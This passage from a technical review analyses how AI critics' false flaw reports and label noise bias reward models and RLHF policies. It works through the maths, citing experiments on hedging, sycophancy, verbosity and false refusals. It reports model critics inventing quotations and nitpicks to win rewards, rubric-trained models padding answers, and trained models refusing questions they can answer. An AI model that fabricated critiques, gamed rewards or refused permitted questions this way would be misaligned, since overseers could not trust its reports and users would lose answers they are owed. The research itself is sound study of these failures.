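In that example, the noise fell on the pair with the clearest winner. Proposition 7 of Menon and colleagues covers the opposite pattern, in which flips are most common when the two answers are nearly tied. The recorded lead is the clean lead multiplied by $1 - 2f$. In this pattern the multiplier grows with the clean lead, so a larger clean share always means a larger recorded share.

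This is enough to preserve the ranking of answers, at least when all pairs appear equally often. If A is truly better than B, it has a larger recorded share of wins against every common rival, wins more comparisons in total and receives the higher score. If the 30% flip rate in the table applied to A against B instead of A against C, the totals would be 134 wins for A and 127 for B.

Menon and colleagues also prove the result for unequal flip rates, provided that the difference $a - b$ does not increase as the first answer's clean share rises. One of their counterexamples shows why this condition is needed. Suppose labels flip only when the first answer's clean share is below 50% and it has lost, and that 40% of those losses are recorded as wins. A first answer with a clean share of 45% then has a recorded share of 67%, well above the 55% recorded for one with a clean share of 55%.

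There is good reason to expect flips from false reports to be somewhat concentrated near ties, because a rater who can barely choose between two answers is easier to sway than one who sees an obvious winner. Nishimori and colleagues also expect annotators to mislabel similar answers more often than distinct ones. But a critic's tendency to invent flaws may depend on an answer's length or subject, which has little to do with how close the two answers are in quality. A long proof can be far better than a short, evasive answer and still receive most of the false reports.

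Models tolerate a lot of noise where it does concentrate near ties. Menon and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten sixes from sevens and flipped labels mostly near the boundary. With 30% of training labels flipped, the model still classified 94.5% of the clean test digits correctly, compared with 99.6% when almost none were flipped. They had first removed ambiguous digits from the data, which made the task easier than judging answers would be.

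### From a correct ranking to a better policy

Even a reward model that ranks all answers correctly will have learned scores that are too close together. But according to Theorem 1 of Nishimori and colleagues, the policy that maximizes such a model's reward, under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, still earns a higher true reward on average than the reference policy. The only other assumptions are that some answers are truly better than others and that the reference policy gives every answer some chance.

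Their simplest argument, which they spell out for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, uses a covariance. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of answer $y$. Its average under the reference policy is 1, because probabilities must still add up to 1. It follows that

$$\text{gain in true reward} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r_{\text{true}}(y),\, w(y)\big)$$

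The exact solution for the policy makes $w$ larger for answers with higher learned scores. If the learned and true scores rank answers in the same order, $w$ rises with the true reward, so the two have a positive covariance.

Suppose three answers are equally likely before training and have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but noise has shrunk their learned scores to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\tau = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the answers probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, which raises the average true reward from 1 to about 1.58. Shrinking all the scores by a factor of ten has the same effect on the policy as making the distance penalty ten times stronger, so a developer could undo it by lowering $\tau$. Real noise shrinks the gaps between scores less evenly. With 20% symmetric flips, even a perfect answer wins only 80% of the recorded comparisons against a hopeless one, so the gap fitted to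 that pair alone cannot exceed 1.39, however large the true gap.

The "policy improvement" guarantee is weaker than its name might suggest. It compares the trained policy only with its starting point, and clean labels might have produced a much better policy. It also requires the reward model to order every pair of answers correctly, so it does not cover a model that gets 95% of them right. To get a correct order from noisy labels, Nishimori and colleagues assume that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data, that the data are unlimited and that the flip rates do not vary with the content. They acknowledge that real preference data often violate the last assumption.

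### Why ignoring the noise can be nearly optimal

If the majority survives, a developer might reasonably do nothing about the noise at all. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, a paper subtitled "Ignorance Is Bliss", prove that this is close to the best available strategy under a condition they state precisely. They measure how much of the clean signal remains in the noisy labels. With two possible labels, this relative signal strength is

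$$\frac{q - \frac{1}{2}}{p - \frac{1}{2}}$$

or zero if the majority has reversed. When flips are equally likely in both directions it equals $1 - 2f$, the same multiplier as before.

Suppose the signal strength is above some level $\kappa$ on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of cases. A learner that simply minimizes its errors on $n$ noisy labels then has an expected clean regret of at most $\varepsilon$, plus a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(\kappa\sqrt{n})$. This bound assumes that the learner can represent the best classifier for the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee much better, because every such method has a worst-case regret of at least $\varepsilon/2$ plus a term that shrinks at nearly the same rate.

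The second term can be averaged out with more data. To reach the same precision as with clean labels, a developer needs about $1/\kappa^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. More data does not reduce the first term, which covers the cases in which noise has reversed the majority or left almost no signal. Ignoring the noise is sensible when a dataset has few such cases.

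The approach also worked in practice. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to image features that another model had learned without labels, made no correction for noise, and achieved the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of photographs with real human labeling mistakes. "Nearly optimal" refers to the worst case, though, so a method that uses information about how the errors arise may do better on a particular dataset.

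### Experiments with random flips

Early evidence from reward models was encouraging. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets and flipped some of the labels at random. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Their predicted preferences drifted towards 50% instead of reversing, as expected from the shrinking lead. These percentages make the models look somewhat better than they were, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%.

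The more recent *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons with seven possible labels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". It replaced some of the labels with random ones and reported the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy |
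|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

Randomizing half the labels reverses far fewer than half of them, which helps explain why the loss was only nine points. A random choice between two labels matches the original half the time, so randomizing half of such labels reverses only a quarter of them. This experiment used seven levels, of which three favour the wrong answer and one is a tie, so randomizing half the labels reversed roughly 21% of them and turned another 7% into ties. This halved the better answer's lead but did not eliminate it.

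Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every label up or down one level at random, and accuracy stayed at 0.846. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but not into the opposite preference, so this result also fits the theory. The evidence is limited, though, because they trained the model with a loss designed for graded labels instead of the usual logistic loss. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the noise. For example, accuracy on the reasoning questions was 0.619 with half the labels randomized and 0.724 with three quarters randomized.

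Random flips do limited harm to the policy as well. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the model's win rate against reference answers, as scored by a model judge, from 84.5% to 79.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on another. The main results do not include the win rate before DPO, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement remained.

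The same researchers found a much steeper decline in a toy task, in which a small network learned from 10,000 comparisons which of two handwritten digits was larger. With the logistic loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% without flips to 73.9% at a flip rate of 20% and 58.3% at 40%. Symmetric flips at a rate below one half should not change the ranking with unlimited data, so the decline comes from having a limited number of comparisons. The network went through its comparisons 100 times and probably memorized many of the wrong labels, while the language models saw theirs once. Wrong labels average out only if the model keeps seeing new comparisons, or at least does not fit each one exactly.

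### Random errors in direct rewards

When a verifier's verdict serves directly as the reward, no comparison takes place, but similar arithmetic applies. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, and a wrong answer earns 1 only if the verifier wrongly accepts it. The difference between their average rewards is

$$J = 1 - \text{wrongful rejection rate} - \text{wrongful acceptance rate}$$

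*Checking the Checkers* explains why this difference matters. Common training methods sample several answers to a prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, so a constant added to every reward drops out and the verifier's errors scale the learning signal by $J$. A verifier that wrongly rejects 30% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 10% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6. In theory, the policy learns more slowly when $J$ is positive, learns nothing when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Some methods also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which scales the signal by a further factor.

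An experiment by Lv and colleagues, which the review covers, gives the most striking result in favour of averaging. They inverted the rewards for 40% of the training questions, so the model was rewarded for wrong answers to those questions and $J$ was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they inverted only 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst.

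The Qwen result may partly reflect what the model already knew. In another experiment in the review, completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, even though $J$ was zero and the model should therefore have learned nothing. That model could also complete more than half of the benchmark's problems from their opening portion, which suggests it had seen them before. If a model already has the right habits, a noisy reward may be enough to bring them out.

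Other results in the review suggest that random errors do more than slow training. In one set of experiments they lowered final scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model, although an unusual training set-up may explain part of the loss. A distance penalty also changes the prediction, because the same penalty weighs more heavily against the reward when $J$ is smaller. The policy then settles closer to its starting point, and longer training won't necessarily close the gap.

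A false flaw report leads to a wrongful rejection, which is less harmful than a wrongful acceptance when errors are random. In code generation experiments with $J$ held at 0.3, training with mostly wrongful rejections reached a score of 16.0 and training with mostly wrongful acceptances reached 14.6, compared with 20.8 without noise.

### Whether the flip rate depends on which answer is better

All the experiments above that flipped or randomized preference labels did so without regard to content. They show that reward models tolerate noise that meets the theorems' conditions, but not that false flaw reports produce such noise. For false reports to average out, the flip rate for a given pair of answers must not depend on which answer is better.

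It helps to write the formula for recorded preferences in a way that isolates the premise. For any flip rates $a$ and $b$,

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \frac{a - b}{2}$$

The middle term is the clean lead, reduced by noise. The last term is a constant bias against the first answer, and it is zero only when $a = b$.

In the earlier pair, the detailed answer makes ten claims and the hedged one makes two. The label flips 29.0% of the time when the detailed answer is better and 4.7% of the time when the hedged one is. If 60% of raters would prefer the detailed answer without the false reports, noise shrinks its margin above 50% from 10 points to 6.6, which would be harmless on its own. The push toward the hedged answer then removes 12.2 points, leaving the detailed answer with 44% of the recorded wins. Overall, 19% of the labels are wrong. If the same number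 of flips had been spread evenly, the detailed answer would have kept 56% of the recorded wins.

More data makes this worse, because the errors average out around the wrong value. With 10 comparisons, the detailed answer still has about a one-in-four chance of winning most of the recorded labels by luck. With 1,000, the chance is about one in 5,000.

False reports reverse the order of this pair only if the detailed answer's clean share is between 50% and 68%. If the critic falsely flags 1% of claims instead of 5%, that range shrinks to between 50% and 53%. So the averaging view can be almost right about the ranking even when its premise is false, provided that flips are rare and most comparisons have a clear winner.

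When a critic invents flaws claim by claim, its false reports average out if both answers contain the same number of claims to check. With ten claims each, a 60% preference shrinks to 56%, and enough comparisons will still recover the right order. When the numbers differ, false reports bias the comparison against the longer answer.

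## The case that false reports act as a penalty on what critics flag

If a critic invents flaws more often in one kind of answer, raters score that kind lower, and the reward model learns to do the same. The false reports then act as a penalty on that kind of answer, so a policy trained for high reward learns to avoid it. More data reinforces the reward model's wrong preference, as in the worked pair of a detailed and a hedged answer.

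McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, would ideally have compared policies trained with and without critiques, but this was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies. They give one reason why that might fail: "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy on a reward model learned from human comparisons.) They also found that longer critiques are more likely to contain hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. If longer answers get longer critiques, they probably get more false reports too.

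### How large a majority false reports can overturn

In the worked pair, let $a$ be the flip rate when the detailed answer is the clean winner and $b$ the rate when the hedged one is. Setting the recorded share $q$ to one half in the formula for recorded preferences, and solving for the clean share $p$, gives the point at which the majority reverses:

$$p^* = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - b}{1 - a - b}$$

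In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive this threshold for class-conditional noise, where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every case. The more general formula from Menon and colleagues allows a different threshold for each pair.

With flip rates of 0.290 and 0.047, the threshold is 0.453/0.663, or 68.3%. The hedged answer therefore wins most of the recorded labels unless more than 68.3% of raters would really prefer the detailed one. If $a = b$, the numerator is exactly half the denominator and the threshold is 50%, however noisy the labels are. This is the case in which errors average out. Otherwise the threshold moves away from 50% by

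$$p^* - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{a - b}{2(1 - a - b)}$$

The difference between the flip rates determines which way the threshold moves, and a high total flip rate makes it move further. If $a$ reaches one half, the threshold reaches 100%. Under the worked pair's assumptions, this happens when the detailed answer makes 23 claims and the hedged one still makes 2. The hedged answer would then win most recorded labels even if every rater would have preferred the detailed one.

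### How large the penalty is

When the answers are equally good, the detailed one wins 37.8% of the recorded labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.622/0.378)$, or about 0.50 points. The table extends the calculation to answers of unequal quality. Its third column shows the result if both flip rates equalled their average, 16.8%, so that the noise favoured neither answer.

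| Raters who prefer the detailed answer | Its lead with clean labels | Its lead with equal flip rates | Its lead with the actual flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much of the damage comes from the errors being one-sided. It stays between 0.49 and 0.59 points in every row, so "penalty" is a fair description. Clearly better answers still score higher, but they lose about half a point beyond the shrinkage that any label noise would cause.

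*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the same mechanism for another possible bias, the effect of stressful working conditions on human raters. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of its own. The arithmetic still applies to any systematic shift, even if raters make their mistakes independently.

When raters share mistakes, they provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This problem may also affect raters who all read the same critic. They would also tend to agree with one another, so checking agreement between raters wouldn't expose the bias.

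Small shifts can matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a preference from 50% to 53% creates a reward gap of 0.12. At $\tau = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3.

### From one pair to a whole class of answers

A reward model scores many hedged and unhedged answers, so predicting its effect on the policy requires adding up the bias over all of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how to do this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their mathematics applies to any behaviour that each answer either has or lacks.

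Applied to hedging, the method starts with every mixed pair, meaning one hedged and one unhedged answer to the same prompt. It converts the recorded preference for the hedged answer into the score difference that would explain it, then averages over pairs drawn from the reference policy:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{hedged beats unhedged})}{P(\text{unhedged beats hedged})}\right]$$

With unlimited data and a flexible reward model, $B$ equals the mean reward gap (the average score of hedged answers minus the average score of unhedged ones) if some set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all the recorded preferences. If every mixed pair were like the pair in the worked example at equal quality, $B$ would be 0.50.

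$B$ can be negative even when hedged answers win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60% of the time against nine out of ten unhedged answers and 1% of the time against the tenth. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is −0.09 because their large disadvantage against the tenth answer outweighs their small advantage against the other nine. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however high the average win rate is.

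False reports make such a rescue less likely. If 29.0% of a detailed answer's wins flip however good it is, it can win at most 71.0% of the recorded comparisons, and its lead can't exceed 0.90 points. A hedged answer that loses only 4.7% of its wins can lead by up to 3.0 points. The limit is probably less strict in practice, because raters are more likely to dismiss a false report about an answer that is obviously better.

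Real preferences rarely fit a single set of scores, and flip rates that vary from pair to pair make the fit worse. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. They also prove a limit on how far a poor fit can hide the bias. If all recorded and predicted shares for mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$, and the predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

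$$\text{mean reward gap} \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

When $B$ is 0.50 and the shares are between 20% and 80%, a reward model with an average error below 8 percentage points is sure to favour hedging.

### How training turns the gap into behaviour

Shapira and colleagues start from the exact solution for the trained policy, which weights each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer is hedged and 0 if it is not. The change in the share of hedged answers is then

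$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g(y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\big]}$$

Hedging therefore increases if and only if it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward. When the learned ranking was correct, the same kind of covariance guaranteed that the true reward improved. Here it increases whatever behaviour the reward model favours, good or bad.

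For a behaviour that is simply present or absent, the formula becomes easier to read. Let $h$ be the share of answers that the reference policy hedges, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ among hedged and unhedged answers:

$$\text{change in hedging} = \frac{h(1-h)(m_1 - m_0)}{h\,m_1 + (1-h)\,m_0}$$

A policy that never hedges has $h = 0$ and can't start, however large the reward. Under weak optimization pressure, the change is approximately

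$$\frac{h(1-h)}{\tau} \times \text{mean reward gap}$$

This is the mean-gap condition: when training first moves the policy, hedging rises if hedged answers score higher on average.

Suppose the reference policy hedges 20% of its answers and every hedged answer scores 0.50 points higher than every unhedged one. The table shows results for the reward multiplied by 1, 3 and 5, which has the same effect as setting $\tau$ to 1, 1/3 and 1/5.

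| Reward multiplied by | Hedging, weak-pressure approximation | Hedging, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 29% |
| 3 | 44% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |

A half-point gap is enough to make hedging the usual response, even though raters consider hedged and unhedged answers equally good. The example leaves out other differences between answers, which may matter more.

Average scores become less reliable for predicting what the policy will produce as optimization pressure increases, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose all hedged answers score 1, while 90% of unhedged answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Hedged answers have the higher average, and hedging rises from 20% to 23% at $\tau = 2$. But it falls to 19% at $\tau = 1$ and below 1% at $\tau = 1/3$, where the policy produces mostly the unhedged answers that score 3. Strong optimization can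 therefore undo a penalty if enough detailed answers escape it and score very well, but few will escape if the reward model has learned to mark down detail in general.

Some developers use the reward model to pick the best of $N$ sampled answers without changing the policy. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this method, with an answer's rank replacing its exponentiated reward, so the size of the gap matters only if it changes the ranking. In the 20% example, a hedged answer wins whenever the sample contains one, whether the gap is 0.05 or 0.50. This happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen. In practice, the scores of hedged and unhedged answers overlap, so the hedged answers' win rate would rise more slowly with $N$.

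### The sycophancy experiments and the minimal correction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's original one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct any mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

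They then used a reward model to select the best of $N$ answers from a different model. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. A policy that others had trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. The best-of-$N$ result confirms the predicted direction, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. The experiments also don't show that biased labels caused the gap.

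Style may also explain some of the gap. Shapira and colleagues caution that their instruction to agree could have produced more assertive answers with less hedging, which reward models may score higher regardless of agreement. Such a bias would counteract the penalty on detail.

The theory carries over to hedging better than the experiments do. The covariance results apply to any behaviour, and $B$ depends on the recorded preferences, not on why raters hold them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, which suggests using independent raters. But independent raters wouldn't remove a bias caused by false reports, because they would still read the same critiques.

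They also derive a minimal correction. Among all policies that show the unwanted behaviour no more often than the reference policy, they find the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer with that behaviour:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \tau \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the 20% example, $\lambda$ is 0.50 at every value of $\tau$, and subtracting it returns hedging to 20%. Calculating $\lambda$ for each prompt would take a lot of work, so they suggest using a single value for all relevant prompts. They did not test the correction, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction also needs a reliable detector of the behaviour, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

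The right amount of hedging is harder to determine, because qualifying an uncertain claim is often correct, whereas agreeing with a false belief is always a mistake. The starting rate of hedging is therefore a questionable limit. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the detailed answer. At $\tau = 1$, training on clean labels would reduce hedging from 20% to 6%, while training on labels affected by false reports would reduce it only to 15%. The minimal correction would subtract nothing, because hedging would not have risen above its starting rate, even though false reports would have more than doubled it relative to clean training.

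### Which behaviour the penalty favours

False reports don't always favour hedging. The direction depends on what the critic wrongly complains about.

| What the critic falsely reports | Answers that collect the most reports | Behaviour the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong claim | Detailed answers with many specific claims | Fewer, weaker claims |
| An omission | Short, direct answers | Longer answers full of caveats and extra material |
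| A danger | Helpful answers on sensitive-sounding subjects | Refusal |

Experiments with one-sided rewards support the first two rows. These experiments mostly penalized real faults, but a false report gives the policy the same signal as a true one, so it should push the policy in a similar direction. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes strict grounding rewards, which penalize unsupported content but not missing content. Under these rewards, one model's answers became much shorter early in training. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained to avoid factual errors often learned to give brief or uninformative answers.

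Rewards for completeness have the opposite effect. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), models trained on grading checklists learn to pad their answers to satisfy "completeness" criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew much longer during training and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Longer answers were associated with criteria that rewarded including something, but not with criteria that rewarded leaving something out.

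The evidence that false reports make models refuse more is less direct. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies false refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless request, and finds that the refusal statements in safety training examples contribute significantly to them. A critic that falsely reports danger would also push a model toward refusing, but models can become too ready to refuse without one.

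The two kinds of complaint about content can offset each other, as a small change to the worked pair shows. Suppose a full answer to the question contains ten claims, and the detailed answer makes all ten while the hedged one makes two. The critic now accepts every claim but falsely calls each missing one a serious omission with probability 0.05. At equal quality, the detailed answer wins 63% of the recorded labels and leads by 0.55 points, so the penalty now falls on brevity. If the critic makes both mistakes at the same rate, each answer gives it ten chances to go wrong, because the detailed answer has ten claims and the hedged one has two claims and eight omissions. The flip rate is then 19.2% in both directions, and the penalty disappears.

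Which mistake is more common therefore matters a great deal. In Jin and Chen's study of code, false claims about logic and boundaries far outnumbered invented requirements, the category closest to a false claim of omission. Complaints about missing steps seem more prominent in critiques of proofs, so those critics may favour longer answers.

Even a critic that makes both mistakes equally often could favour vagueness, because a broad statement covers a topic while giving the critic little to dispute. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports a similar effect in a model rewarded for accuracy and detail, which added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Its measured accuracy and detail both improved, yet its answers beat the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Giving detail more weight in the reward produced 88% more factual claims than the original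 model made, with a win rate of 45.7%.

Reward models may already favor vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to make them vaguer and compared reward models' choices with those of human raters. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, generally because the models scored the vaguer version higher. The paper suggests that vague statements attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove false, which is close to the mechanism described here. It did not test that explanation, and its experiment did not involve critics. It also uses "vague" to mean making many unspecific claims, which differs from making few claims or qualifying them.

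### Whether the penalty is the same for every answer

If false reports lower the score of every answer to a prompt by the same number of points, the deduction cancels out and the policy doesn't change. The deduction can vary between prompts, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. So a critic that is far too strict about every answer on tax law would not, by itself, make those answers more cautious.

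This objection is mathematically correct if the penalty is constant per answer, but a critic's mistakes may instead impose a constant penalty per claim. Suppose each false report takes one point off an answer's score. At a false-flag rate of 5% per claim, the detailed answer, with ten claims, loses 0.5 points on average, and the hedged one, with two, loses 0.1. The 0.4-point difference still pushes the policy toward hedging.

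Only differences between answers to the same prompt count as evidence here, which rules out some of the findings on uneven false reports. If models are too strict about every estimate in physics, for instance, the penalty may well be the same for every answer to a given question. Complaints about convention are stronger evidence against the objection. The verifier that rejected a valid proof because it built the Borel sets from closed intervals would presumably have accepted the same proof with open intervals.

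Developers could test the objection on their own critic with Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting method. A model would rewrite each correct answer with fewer specific claims, then rewrite the result to restore them, so that both versions had similar traces of rewriting. If the critic reported false flaws equally often in both versions, and raters believed those reports equally often, there would be no penalty on detail.

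Even a critic that treats all substantive answers alike may flag nothing in a refusal, because a refusal makes no claims to dispute. With the worked pair's error rates, an answer that makes ten claims wins most of the recorded comparisons with a refusal only if at least 74% of raters would really prefer the answer. A good answer to a harmless question should easily get that much support, so refusals would gain most on questions where raters already have doubts about answering.

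## Do trained models become hedged or overcautious?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether false flaw reports make a trained model hedge. The test would need several policies, each trained on comparisons informed by a critic with a different false-report rate. Researchers would count how many correct claims each policy makes, how often it qualifies them, and how often it refuses a harmless request. McAleese and colleagues found a similar experiment too expensive for CriticGPT. It would have needed a separate round of human data collection for each balance between caught bugs and invented ones.

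That was in 2024, with human contractors doing the rating. Model raters should make the experiment much cheaper now. Critics that invent more flaws also tend to catch more real ones, so the researchers would have to add false reports by hand and leave the real ones unchanged. They would also need a control group with the same number of false reports, each equally likely to fall on either answer, because only one-sided reports should create a penalty.

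### Policies trained with a critic

Elasky and colleagues measured critics and judges together but did not train a policy on the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version and also read a critique in the other. The model being trained wrote the critiques too, and in that role it earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

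This gave the critic an incentive to make things up. With the standard judge, it learned to point out skipped steps, but also to nitpick the wording of problems, such as whether numbers should be real or complex. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them.

The solver still did better with a critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while the solver trained without a critic peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In a harsher test with the weak judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead. It invented arithmetic errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar pattern in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, where the solver improved while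 the critic learned to win with spurious critiques.

These results are reassuring about accuracy, but they don't show whether training makes models hedge. Each problem had a single final answer, and solutions that didn't give one in the required format received a penalty, so the policy had no cautious option. The critic also improved many verdicts, which may have outweighed the harm from the flaws it invented.

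*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested open-ended medical and scientific questions, where a policy can hedge. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the researchers varied whether it wrote a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. Policies trained on judgements with the critique after the verdict had or tied for the best average score in 12 of 16 settings.

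The order mattered most with a weak judge. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, one small policy scored 0.302 on science questions when the critique came first, 0.340 with no critique and 0.346 when the critique came last. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the same policy scored about 0.33 in all three cases. The paper suggests that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict. If so, false reports of errors could be part of the cause, but so could critiques that wrongly praise an answer. The experiment did not measure hedging.

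### Twelve verdicts that taught a model to refuse

The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment that used verdicts without critiques. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The graders included model judges of about the same size as the trained models, and the researchers could make a judge stricter by raising the probability of correctness it required to accept an answer.

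One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, although none of those questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states.

To find the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each model refused after training. The random rejections in the last row make the models abstain as often overall as models trained with the strict judges.

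| Training signal | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% | 0% |
| Copied verdicts, none of the twelve rejected | 31% | 15% |
| Copied verdicts, four of the twelve rejected | 85% | 41% |
| Copied verdicts, all twelve rejected | 97% | 76% |
| Answer key plus random rejections | 50% | 19% |

The effect did not depend on an unusually strict grader. When the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting the twelve answers still raised Llama's refusal rate on questions about former-state capitals from 5% to 90%, though Llama abstained on only 6 to 8% of all questions. Llama could still name the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 95% of the cases it had refused.

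False rejections clearly explain this result, because the researchers changed nothing else. The last row also supports the idea that errors do more damage when they fall on one kind of answer. But random rejections were far from harmless, and the scoring rule shows why. Suppose a grader rejects a share $\rho$ of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. An answer with probability $c$ of being correct then earns $c(1-\rho)$ on average, so answering pays better than abstaining only if

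$$c > \frac{0.5}{1 - \rho}$$

If the grader never rejects correct answers, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the grader rejects 38% of them, the model should answer only when it is at least 81% sure. Random errors can average out between two answers that are equally likely to be falsely rejected, but "I don't know" is never falsely rejected, so even evenly spread false rejections favour it.

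One of the answer keys compared answers with short reference strings and rejected 37 to 39% of the correct ones, across all kinds of question. With this key, Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

The same arithmetic may explain why four rejections did so much damage. The training set contained 17 questions about former-state capitals, and Llama initially answered 12 correctly. If the grader rejected four of those and all five wrong answers, it accepted 8 of 17, or 47%. That is just below the rate needed for answering every question in the category to earn more reward than abstaining. A model that could tell which of its answers were right would still gain by answering some of the questions.

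The trained models also became more extreme than their judges. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. The problem was visible only in a breakdown by type of question, not in the usual statistics. Overall, models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections.

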